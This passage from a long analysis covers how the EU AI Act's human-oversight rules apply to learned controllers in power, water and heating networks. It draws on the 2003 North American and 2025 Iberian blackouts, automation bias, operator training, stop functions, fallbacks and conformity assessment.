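| 14:32 | A neighbouring grid company phones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it. |
| 14:41 | The main server that hosts the alarm function fails, and a backup takes over. |
| 14:54 | The backup fails as well. |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects. No alarm sounds. |
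| 15:32 | A second line disconnects. |
| 15:41 | A third line disconnects. |
| About 15:42 | The control room recognises that its alarms are not working. |
| 16:05 | Another major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread across the region. |

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The operators worked for almost an hour and a half without alarms and assumed from the quiet screens that the grid was healthy. Their technical staff received an automatic message about the failed server at 14:41 and restarted it, but did not tell the control room. The restart did not restore the alarms.

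The software stopped sending alarms altogether, so there was no wrong alarm for anyone to question. Article 14(4)(a) covers this kind of failure in a learned controller if "dysfunctions" includes silence, as it surely should. The regular running signal that a provider can record in the log would also help if a separate program raised an alarm when the signal stopped. Such a check is inexpensive, and engineers have used it for decades. It would catch a program that has stalled, but not a detector that is running normally and has misread a leak.

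The case also shows a limit of the Act. FirstEnergy's alarm software was ordinary code, and a similar product today would probably not be an AI system. Article 14 would then not apply to it, even if operators depended on it to notice that a high-risk AI controller had failed. The controller's provider could name the alarm as an oversight measure for the deployer to put in place, but the utility itself would have to make sure the alarm is reliable.

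Neighbouring companies phoned the operators during the afternoon with reports that did not match the screens, and the operators discounted these reports at first. A control room can prepare for this by treating conflicting outside reports as a reason to check the automation before dismissing them.

### One system at a time

Article 14 refers throughout to "the high-risk AI system", so each provider has to enable people to understand the capacities and limits of its own product and to detect that product's faults. No provider has to enable operators to understand what several products do together.

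In the earlier example, the pump controller and the power-cutting software both worked as designed, but together they made the pressure swing. A grid company could have the same problem if it buys learned controllers for its transformers and its batteries from different vendors, and both react to a drop in voltage and together raise it too far. An operator who checks the two screens separately will find no anomaly in either.

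The number of combinations grows quickly. With n controllers there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

possible pairs, so two controllers make one pair, five make ten and ten make forty-five. Most pairs will never interact, but someone has to find out which ones do.

The 2026 amendment improves cooperation only within a single system. The amended Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. A vendor that sold both controllers as one system would have to deal with the voltage swings under its own duties, but two vendors selling them separately would not need such an agreement, because neither supplies the other.

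The Act leaves some room for a broader reading. Oversight measures must fit the "context of use", and a room with four other controllers is a different context from an empty one. If a provider knows that its product reacts badly to fast-acting batteries, that reaction is arguably one of the "relevant limitations" that operators must be able to understand. But a provider cannot describe in advance a competitor's product that the customer buys three years later.

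The operator also has to divide attention among all the products. Each provider may reasonably consider one extra screen and four kinds of warning proportionate for its system, but five such providers give one person five screens and twenty kinds of warning. Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of competition between tasks with complacency. Every system could comply with Article 14 while the room as a whole became harder to oversee.

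A grid company can reduce the problem by testing the controllers together in a simulator before connecting them, and by showing operators all automatic actions on the same equipment in one place. CORDIS describes a "hypervision" tool in AI4REALNET that combines AI recommendations with visual context for the operator. The project is also developing AI agents that negotiate with each other under human supervision. These are research tools. A utility using products from different vendors would need to ask in its contracts for the vendors to open their interfaces.

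### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They approve of the attention to human behaviour but think the duty is badly designed. It requires only awareness of automation bias, although some measures that reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, do not make anyone more aware of it. A provider could easily treat Article 14(4)(b) as a notice requirement and add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual.

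The duty to address automation bias falls on providers, who are either the wrong party or only one of the right ones. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control staffing, shift length, training and the pace of work. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the obligation anyway, because the training and support required by Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a grid company can answer that the legislators named the bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

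Enforcement would be difficult too. A single missed fault proves little about bias, because the operator may have misjudged the evidence for other reasons. An authority would need many decisions or a repeat experiment, which is expensive, to show bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions, the information operators received and the time stamps in the logs. The time stamps could show, for example, that an operator approved 200 recommendations in ten minutes, too quickly to have examined them.

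Some of their objections are weaker for infrastructure than for the recruitment and court cases they also discuss. They point out that people often disagree about what the correct decision would have been, as when a provider and an employer use different definitions of fairness. Control room staff can usually settle the matter afterwards by checking, for example, whether the pressure fell below 2.5 bar. They may still not know whether a different action would have prevented the drop, but engineers can replay the logged data to find out.

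Laux and Ruschemeier partly accept a defence of the legislators' approach. Psychologists are still working out what causes automation bias with AI systems and what reduces it, so a law that prescribed particular remedies might make a bad one mandatory. A strict duty to prevent over-reliance could also push providers to design systems that encourage operators to reject good advice, and the deployer would bear the consequences of the mistakes. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 14, so any improvement will have to come from standards, guidance or the companies themselves.

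*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 into 87 items and finds that most impose processes and documentation, while only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. A provider used to such requirements is likely to treat point (b) as another documentation task unless a standard or an authority requires more.

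### Training, deliberate errors and measured detection

Training is the remedy companies know best, but the evidence for it depends on the kind of training. Letting people experience a failure does more than telling them about automation bias, which seems to do little. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. They still did not check everything, and some participants followed a false diagnosis. The experiment was small and short, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts in daily work.

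Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and practise in a simulator where that is impossible. This maintains the knowledge they need to recognise an unacceptable command. A water company could do it with one pump at a quiet hour, at little risk. A company whose learned controller coordinates a whole region probably could not, and would need the simulator.

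To comply with point (b), the Spanish guide from AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it in training and before the system goes live, then analyses how people responded. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and give the correct dose. AESIA also recommends testing what people have learned in training and paying special attention when a new version arrives. It developed the guide with companies in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out compliance before the law applies. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendment.

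For a pump controller, the provider could replay a cold night from the logs and make the software slow a pump that it should speed up. The trainer would record whether the operator noticed, how long it took and what revealed the fault. A second exercise could freeze the controller so that it sent nothing, as in the 2003 case. The provider's instructions would have to describe how to set up the exercises, and each retraining of the model would be a reason to repeat them.

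AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live operation could cause a real one. This is sensible, but it weakens the test, because people who know they are being tested look for mistakes, and finding five errors in an hour is little like finding one in a year of normal work. Airports use a compromise for baggage screening, in which the X-ray machine occasionally projects the image of a weapon into a real passenger's bag and reveals that it was artificial as soon as the screener responds. An advisory tool could similarly give an occasional false recommendation, if the software blocked the action and revealed the test at once. This would not work for a controller that acts on its own, because the only realistic error would be a real command.

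Either method produces a number that Article 14 does not require and AESIA's guide does not set a target for, the share of wrong outputs that operators catch. The number needs care. Suppose an operator sees 100 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong, and rejects 4 of the wrong ones and 19 of the correct ones:

detection rate = 4 / 5 = 80%
false rejection rate = 19 / 95 = 20%

Only 4 of the 23 rejections were justified, although the detection rate looks good. An operator who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%. A company therefore has to report the detection rate, the share of rejections that were justified, and the time each decision took.

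Small tests also give only a rough estimate of how often an operator catches errors. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even an operator who catches all 30 of 30 could plausibly miss almost one in ten in the long run. A company can get a more precise figure by combining the results of all its operators over several years, or vendors can pool results from many customers, but pooling hides differences between day and night shifts.

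Laux and Ruschemeier consider such tests the potential "gold standard" and propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias, or at least contain a checklist that psychologists have verified. They doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require testing from every provider of a high-risk system, because of the cost. Cost is a weaker objection for large grid companies, many of which already train their operators in simulators and would mainly have to add wrong outputs to the exercises. The objection does apply to a small water company, whose vendor would have to supply the simulator along with the controller.

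Better design can also reduce what operators have to catch. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for a grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that they are paying attention before they have to decide. They also describe interfaces that show operators patterns in their own behaviour, which would suit point (b) better than a warning in a manual. An operator could learn that she accepted every recommendation after 3 a.m. last month. The alert depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence, which may be too high in unfamiliar conditions. An independent check on the measurements, such as an alarm at 4 bar that does not use the controller's software, would still work.

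## Overriding or stopping a failing controller

An operator who recognises a wrong command still has to keep it from doing damage, and Article 14(4) of the AI Act ends with two points about that. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to:

- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
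- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

### What the two points require

An operator can disregard a tool that only gives advice. If a leak detector recommends closing a valve and she thinks the recommendation is wrong, she leaves the valve open. If a controller acts on its own, she has to override it by substituting her own command, or reverse a command that the equipment has already carried out.

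If an operator speeds up a pump by hand while the controller is still sending it a new command every ten seconds, the next command may slow it down again. An effective override has to keep the pump under manual control until the operator releases it. Point (d) does not mention this, but an override that lasts ten seconds would hardly be the effective oversight that paragraph 1 requires.

How quickly an operator can reverse a command depends on the equipment. An operator can usually move a transformer back to its earlier setting in a minute or so, but refilling a reservoir that a controller drained overnight takes hours of pumping. Even if the provider makes a command reversible, its effects may last. Delaying or limiting such commands would protect people better than an undo function.

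Point (e) requires that the AI system can halt in a "safe state", a term the Act does not define. The better reading is that the process it controls must be safe after the system stops, so the fallback is part of the stop function. Paragraph 2 directs oversight at risks to health and safety, and a grid without voltage control can endanger people even when the software that ran it has stopped. For that reason, a provider would find it hard to defend the argument that a stopped program does no harm and is therefore always in a safe state.

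The operator also needs permission to act. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary authority, but lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff. A heating company might require its operators to phone a manager before halting a controller, which may do no harm if the network takes hours to cool. In a grid control room, the same rule would prevent the operator from stopping the controller in time.

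### Technical feasibility and backup plans

The condition "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) applies only to measures that the provider builds into the system. A provider that cannot build in a stop function still has to find a measure that the deployer can carry out, such as a switch that disconnects the controller from the pumps. Because the condition is about technical feasibility, high cost alone should not excuse a provider from building a measure in.

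The paragraph does not cover cases where neither party can give a person enough time to intervene. On a strict reading, nobody could lawfully sell such a system for a high-risk use, because people cannot effectively oversee it. On a lenient reading, "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 lets the provider rely on automatic safeguards where a person would be too slow. The lenient reading is more practical, but a provider could abuse it by declaring human intervention infeasible when it is only inconvenient.

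On the engineering side, Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This gives some protection against two controllers disturbing each other, which Article 14 does not address. Article 15(4) also mentions redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup keeps the service going by other means, while a fail-safe plan makes the equipment safe even if the service stops.

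The provider must take measures, but the wording lets it choose measures other than a fallback. For a controller that a network depends on from minute to minute, Article 14(4)(e) is probably the stronger source of a duty to provide one, because without a fallback the controller often cannot halt in a safe state. The 2026 amendment did not settle the matter, because it changed Articles 11 and 17 but none of the articles between them.

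### The time a person has

An operator can prevent harm only if four steps fit into the time available:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time from the start of the error to the harm

The time needed to act includes the time the equipment takes to respond. In the hypothetical January night, the pressure started at 4.7 bar, fell by 0.1 bar a minute and would have reached the dangerous level of 2.5 bar after 22 minutes. The operator noticed after 12. If she needs 4 minutes to find out what is wrong, 1 to decide and 3 for the fallback to take over and stop the fall, she succeeds after 20 minutes, with 2 to spare. Had she noticed after 15 minutes, she would have needed until minute 23 and failed. An alarm at 4 bar would have alerted her after 7 minutes and left a margin of 7.

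An operator could save time by stopping the controller first and diagnosing the fault later. This works only if the fallback is good enough to use whenever she doubts the controller. If she distrusts the fallback, she will first want to be sure that the controller is at fault, and the network may not withstand the minutes of delay.

When estimating how long operators need to override or stop a controller, a company should use the slow results from exercises, preferably ones run on a night shift with other alarms active. If operators need 8 minutes on average but one in ten needs 15, a company that plans for 8 will sometimes fail to intervene in time.

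The time available to override or stop a failing controller depends mostly on the process. In the table below, the fast voltage figure comes from the investigation into the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which is summarised in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission companies. The frequency figures are the activation times for reserves in continental Europe. The other rows give typical orders of magnitude, and each company would have to measure its own network.

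| Process | Time scale | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | A relay and breaker clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second | Beforehand, by choosing the settings; afterwards, by restoring supply |
| Grid frequency | The fastest reserves respond fully within 30 seconds, the next automatic ones within 5 minutes, manual ones in about 12 minutes | In the slowest stage |
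| Grid voltage, fast collapse | 27 seconds between the first major disconnection and the last | Beforehand only |
| Grid voltage, slow drift | Minutes to hours | Throughout, by switching lines and equipment |
| Traffic signals | The monitor reacts to conflicting greens in under a second; one cycle of the lights takes one to two minutes | On timing and queues, not on conflicting greens |
| Gas pressure | Seconds at a local regulator; hours in a long pipeline, which stores gas | In the pipeline |
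| Water | Seconds for a pressure surge after a pump stops; minutes for a steady fall in pressure; hours for a reservoir | On reservoirs, and on a steady fall if an alarm gives warning |
| District heating | Up to several hours before colder water reaches distant customers and their buildings cool | On temperature, not on a burst pipe |

In the same water network, a person can supervise a learned controller that plans the filling of reservoirs, but not one that closes large valves, because a valve that shuts too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge through the main within seconds. A provider can therefore learn little from a controller's sector about whether a stop button helps, and has to consider the fastest harm that the controller's own commands can cause.

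### The clock of 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. None of these was a learned controller, so the event is useful here only for its measured timeline of a fast failure.

A grid's voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power. In Spain, many of the generators that were absorbing reactive power disconnected when the voltage rose. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

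| Time | Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | The voltage on the main grid is below 420 kilovolts (kV) and begins to rise in many places |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | About 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several provinces |
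| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | Protection devices have now cut the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Shunt reactors are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and in Spain people connect and disconnect them manually. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E, and the operators could not connect the rest soon enough. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) explains that operators had disconnected reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pushing the voltage down.

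Events moved more slowly in the morning before the collapse. The first significant voltage variations appeared at 10:30, two hours earlier. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) describes two periods of oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Control room staff in Spain and France had minutes to respond, and they damped the oscillations by changing power flows. These measures also raised the voltage, which reduced the margin for handling the next problem.

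### An invented case: the voltage controller starts to err

Suppose a grid company uses a learned controller to manage a whole region's voltage by sending commands to batteries and transformers every ten seconds. On a bright spring day with little demand, the voltage is 415 kV. The controller has seen few such days in training, and at second 0 it begins ordering batteries that have been absorbing reactive power to supply it instead. The voltage rises, and events then follow the Iberian timetable, with the first major disconnection after 57 seconds. Stopping the controller later than that would not bring the lost generators back.

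All the reaction times below are invented, and they assume an operator who is awake, at her desk and not misled by automation bias.

| Arrangement | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 40 s | 60 s | 20 s | 10 s | 130 s |
| Operator with an alarm | 10 s | 30 s | 10 s | 10 s | 60 s |
| Operator with an alarm and a standing order to press Stop | 10 s | none | 5 s | 10 s | 25 s |
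| Automatic limit | 1 s | none | none | 1 s | 2 s |

An operator acting alone presses Stop 46 seconds after the whole system has collapsed. Diagnosis may take longer than the one minute assumed. The trade publication pv magazine reports that Spanish operators could not see in real time how far the reactive power from generators fell short of what the system required. Without this information, an operator who sees the voltage rise has to work out whether the cause is the controller, the weather or a power station.

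Even with an alarm, the operator is up to three seconds too late. The alarm in the table would also have to respond to how quickly the voltage is rising, or to a disagreement between the controller's commands and a simple calculation. An alarm set at 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe, would not have sounded near Granada until after the first disconnection. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems. Enlit, an energy news service, reports that the investigators recommended larger reserves and appropriate alarm settings for rapid changes in voltage.

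The standing order saves the 30 seconds of diagnosis and leaves 32 seconds to spare, but it also halts the controller at every false alarm. If that happened once a week, operators would soon start to check before pressing the button, which would bring back the delay. The order also depends on a fallback that works immediately.

### What an automatic limit can and cannot do

An automatic limit is a rule, separate from the learned model, that corrects commands before they reach the equipment. The simplest kind keeps a command between a lower and an upper value. Suppose a battery can absorb (negative) or supply (positive) up to 100 units of reactive power, and a rule forbids it to supply any while the voltage is above 410 kV. If the controller orders +50 while the voltage is above that level, the limit changes the command to 0.

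That is not enough, because moving the battery from −80 to 0 still deprives the grid of 80 units of absorption while the voltage is rising. A second rule could limit how quickly the setting changes, for instance to 5 units per command. The controller sends six commands in the first 57 seconds, so the battery would still be absorbing 50 units when the first disconnection was due. The disconnection might then come later or not at all, and an operator with an alarm would gain more than the three seconds she lacked. Limits and people work well together because a limit lengthens the time on the right-hand side of the condition.

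The limit can fail too. If it reads the same broken sensor as the controller, both will be wrong. A limit on commands cannot detect a controller that has gone silent, so the company still needs a separate check for silence, which should also start the fallback. Engineers can also choose the wrong values. Power Magazine reports that some Spanish generators had protection thresholds below the required level, so they disconnected too early, and that some disconnected at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

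A limit must also guard against the right danger. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when generation falls short, and on 28 April these worked as designed. However, Power Magazine explains that they were meant mainly for falling frequency and could not stop a cascade that began with high voltage. Disconnecting customers usually raises the voltage further.

The investigators recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that this equipment is not a suitable replacement for the continuous voltage control that power stations must provide. Red Eléctrica has an interest in shifting attention from its own switching to the generators, but the engineering is sound, because a reactor is either on or off, whereas a generator can adjust gradually. The two positions are compatible, since faster switching can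 still help.

### Whether a limit counts as human oversight

An automatic limit clearly helps a provider meet the resilience requirement in Article 15. It is less clear whether the limit also counts under Article 14, because the points in its paragraph 4 are about what "natural persons" can do.

The history of the AI Act's human oversight provision offers some support for counting built-in operating limits as oversight. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces human oversight back to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, which gave four examples: a person approves an output before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person monitors the system and can disable it in real time, or designers build in operating limits, at which the system might hand the decision to a human. An earlier expert group had suggested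 that less human supervision could be acceptable if systems were tested more extensively.

The Act's final wording is more demanding than the fourth example in the White Paper, which is not law. Point (e) describes a person who can interrupt the system. A controller with excellent limits but no stop function would probably not satisfy it, at least where a stop function is feasible and some of the possible errors are slow. The voltage controller can also make slow errors, such as keeping the voltage a little too high all afternoon, and its limits may not catch them.

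If a human had to be able to correct even the fastest errors, learned controllers would be ruled out of jobs that have never relied on human speed. Protection relays act without approval, and forbidding that would make the grid more dangerous. The most defensible arrangement is for an automatic limit to handle errors that are too fast for people, while people set how tight the limit is, learn immediately when it has acted, and can take over or halt the controller. Article 14(3) allows this because it ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but a market surveillance authority would still have to accept that Article 14(4) does not require more.

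### Stopping the controller does not stop the process

An emergency stop works on a machine saw because the saw is harmless once it stops turning, but most infrastructure has no such safe state. When an operator halts a voltage controller, current keeps flowing, customers keep switching things on and off, and the voltage must still stay within its permitted range, so something else must take over from the controller.

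Shutting down the process as well is sometimes right, for instance when a gas pipe is leaking into a building, but it always causes disruption. Households without gas lose their heating, and technicians may have to visit each home before the supply can resume. After the Iberian blackout, parts of Spain were without electricity for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine. Several attempts to restart areas from their own power stations failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours.

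Which state is safe can also depend on the time of day. Flashing amber lights at a road junction leave drivers to give way to each other, which may be safe enough at 3 a.m. but dangerous in the evening rush. A provider that names a single safe state in its instructions should therefore say when it applies.

### Holding the last setting

The simplest fallback leaves every device where the last command put it. It needs no extra software and causes no sudden change, so it suits a short interruption such as a server restart. It fails if the last command was wrong. An operator who stops the voltage controller after 25 seconds would freeze the batteries at whatever harmful setting they had reached, unless the fallback restores the last setting from before the error. To do that, the system must know when the error began.

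Holding a setting fixed also fails when conditions change. A pump speed that suits 3 a.m. will be too low at 7 a.m., when people take showers. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that operators had put the direct-current link to France into a fixed-power mode to damp the oscillations, which was a sensible choice at the time. But the link kept exporting power to France while Spain's generators were disconnecting one after another, and it was the last connection to fail.

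### Returning to fixed rules

The second fallback is an ordinary programmed controller, such as the proportional rule for a pump. Operators can read the rule and engineers can test it thoroughly, so it is probably the best choice for most networks, although it has three common weaknesses.

The fallback that takes over when a controller is stopped may respond to the wrong quantity. Spanish wind and solar plants, for example, followed a fixed rule that kept their reactive power in proportion to their output. Under such a rule, a solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts absorbs only 12 when it reduces its output to 60 megawatts, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs more absorption. ENTSO-E lists this rule among the causes of the April 2025 Iberian blackout. A fallback of this kind would make a fast voltage problem worse.

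Switching instantly to the fallback can also cause a pressure surge, for example when the learned controller runs a pump at 900 revolutions per minute and the fixed rule calls for 1,040. Engineers prevent this by starting the fallback at the current setting and changing the speed gradually. At 10 revolutions per minute each second, the change would take 14 seconds, which count toward the time condition.

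The company may also have used up the margin that the old fixed rule needs. Suppose the learned controller keeps the voltage within 2 kV of its target and the old rule only within 8 kV. Because a higher voltage reduces losses, the company raises its target to 415 kV. This is safe with the learned controller, which keeps the voltage at or below 417 kV. If that controller is stopped, the old rule could let the voltage reach 423 kV, above the 420 kV limit. To keep the old rule usable as a fallback, the company would have to lower its target to 412 kV, giving up part of the saving that justified buying the learned controller. Articles 14 and 15 do not mention this choice, which belongs to the deployer.

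### Manual control

With manual control, operators set the equipment themselves. This is the most flexible fallback, because a person can respond to a situation that no rule covers, but it is also the slowest. If one operator takes over 40 transformers and needs 30 seconds for each, one round takes 20 minutes, and by then the first may need attention again.

Operators' own actions can also upset the network. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that on the morning of 28 April voltage in Spain was unusually sensitive to changes in generation, trade with neighbouring countries and operators' actions. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which sponsored the study, had an interest in how the blame was shared. But the finding fits the account by ENTSO-E's investigators, who found that measures against the oscillations raised the voltage. An operator who reversed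 all the controller's battery commands at once might push the voltage from too high to too low.

The loss of skill that Bainbridge described further weakens manual control as a fallback, because operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Ten years after a company installs a learned controller, few of its operators may have set a transformer by hand outside training. The fallback will have weakened without anyone deciding to weaken it, and the instructions for use will still list manual control as the way to halt the system safely.

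Regular practice is the remedy. For power grids, the investigators recommended realistic tests every three years for the power stations that restart a dead network, and regular joint drills of the emergency plans. A company could likewise switch off its learned controller on a quiet day every month, time the takeover and run on the fallback for a few hours. This would keep staff in practice and reveal any outdated rule before an emergency. The timing would also give the company a measured figure for the last step of the time condition.

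The stop function also needs testing. If the command to halt travels through the same server as the controller, a fault in that server can disable both. In 2003, the backup for FirstEnergy's alarm server failed 13 minutes after it took over. If the controller runs on a vendor's computers elsewhere, the stop button also has to work when the connection fails. A hardwired switch at the substation or pumping station avoids both problems.

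### Google's cooling system

Google built many of these safeguards into a learned controller years before the Act. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators carried out the recommendations but found that this took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018 the companies announced that the software now directly controlled cooling in several data centres.

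Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It chose the combination that should use the least energy while respecting a set of safety constraints, and sent it to the data centre. There the local control system checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out. The designers added other safeguards:

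- The software estimated its own uncertainty and discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
- A monitor watched for breaches of the constraints and for a lost connection.
- After a breach, the system moved to a neutral state, and fixed rules took over.
- The handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- Operators could leave the AI mode at any time.

The operators also kept the system within narrower limits than the equipment allowed, which reduced the possible energy savings. Even so, Google reported that savings grew from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months.

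This fits the time condition well. An operator cannot check every command from a system that reads thousands of sensors, but with one command every five minutes she can often take over before the servers overheat. The local control system catches impossible commands before she has to act. However, conditions were favourable because Google owned the building, the software and the cooling plant, so it did not have to rely on a vendor's instructions for use. The figures are also Google's own, and its announcement did not state how often the fallback had taken over or how well it had worked.

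Jim Gao, an engineer who had led the work at Google, co-founded Phaidra in 2019 to sell learned control to industrial plants. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two commercial buildings. Running a regional grid is very different, because the controller has to respond much faster and a failure affects far more people.

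### The draft standard on human oversight

The standards bodies are working on the same questions of time and fallback. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, the only part that is free to read, lists the subjects covered but not the requirements. The full draft costs at least 105.20 euros.

| Clause | Heading or subject | Where it matters for a controller |
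|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe | How long people have to respond |
| 5.2.4 | Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Failures that are too fast for anyone |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict | Several alarms or systems competing for one operator |
| 5.3 | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring | The choice between watching, alarms and later checks |
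| 5.4 | Measures that the deployer carries out, with limits on residual risk | How much a provider may leave to the control room |
| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias | Whether operators catch wrong outputs |
| 5.7.2 to 5.7.4 | Disregard, override, reverse | The functions in point (d) |
| 5.7.5 | Safe state transition | The stop function in point (e) |

The clause on infeasible intervention matters most for the voltage controller. If the final text lets a provider rely on an automatic limit after showing that a person would be too slow, it will strongly support the lenient reading of Article 14. The clause might instead require extra safeguards or a narrower use, which would be closer to the strict reading. The table of contents does not show which. The clauses on the reaction timeframe, infeasibility and selecting measures all begin on the same page, so none can be long.

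The three kinds of measure in clause 5.3 correspond roughly to the invented case. The operator alone relies on continuous monitoring, and the operator with an alarm relies on alert-triggered intervention. An engineer who studies the battery commands the next day is doing retrospective review, which can improve the controller but comes too late to save the grid. Clause 5.3 has no separate heading for an automatic limit.

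Like the logging draft, this one is not sector-specific, so it is unlikely to set times in seconds for voltage or minutes for water pressure. CEN-CENELEC describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, listed the planned contents when human oversight was still to be part of a broader standard. They included the link between oversight and risk management, measures for deployers, and what to put in the instructions for use about the skills of the people in charge.

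A grid or water company can ask a vendor to state in the contract the shortest time in which the controller's commands could cause harm, how long the fallback takes to assume control, and which settings the fallback starts from. The company can then time its own operators in a simulator and check whether their response time plus the fallback's takeover time is shorter than the time to harm.

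## How compliance is shown, checked and enforced

A utility that demands takeover times in a contract is checking the system itself. The AI Act has a separate procedure for establishing that a controller meets Articles 8 to 15. For infrastructure, the provider carries out this procedure alone.

### The provider's self-assessment

Before a provider sells a high-risk system or puts it into service, it must complete a conformity assessment. Under Article 43(2), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, providers of infrastructure systems use a procedure called internal control, in which no notified body takes part. Annex VI gives the provider three tasks:

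- verify that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for matters such as design, testing and correction, complies with Article 17
- examine its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements
- verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. By signing, it takes responsibility for compliance. A CE marking on a pump controller therefore means that the vendor considers the product compliant, though nobody else has necessarily checked it.

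Providers of AI for critical infrastructure may assess their own systems through internal control, even when no harmonised standard exists. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute, and must otherwise go to a notified body.

Self-assessment is defensible because few outside assessors are likely to understand both learned models and grid control, and a certificate from one who does not would add delay and false confidence. But the provider has a commercial interest in the result, and the rules treat products differently in ways that are hard to justify. AI in a gas boiler may need an outside assessment, because Article 43(3) requires such products to follow the procedure in their own product law, while a learned controller for a whole region's voltage needs none.

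The Commission can change this through a delegated act. It must first consider how well internal control prevents or limits risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There can be no evidence of how well internal control works until providers have used it for some time. Capacity is also an obstacle, because the European Union's 2026 amendment listed the types of system for which a notified body can seek designation, and apart from general technology codes, the list covers only regulated products and biometrics. The Commission would probably have to add infrastructure to that list too.

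Under Article 46, a national authority may let a provider put a system into service before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting key infrastructure. After a blackout, for example, a grid company might want a new voltage controller within weeks. The authority may grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, so an outside body has to examine the controller, which the ordinary procedure does not require. The authorisation is temporary, and the other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

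### Registration

Providers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database. Article 49(5) requires critical infrastructure systems to be registered only at national level, presumably because a public list of the software that runs Europe's grids would help attackers. The provision does not specify who must register these systems, what details to give, or who may see the entries.

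A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must still register in the EU database, even if its product is for infrastructure. A water company searching there for pump software could therefore find products whose providers claimed the exemption, but not the ones that have to meet Articles 13 and 14.

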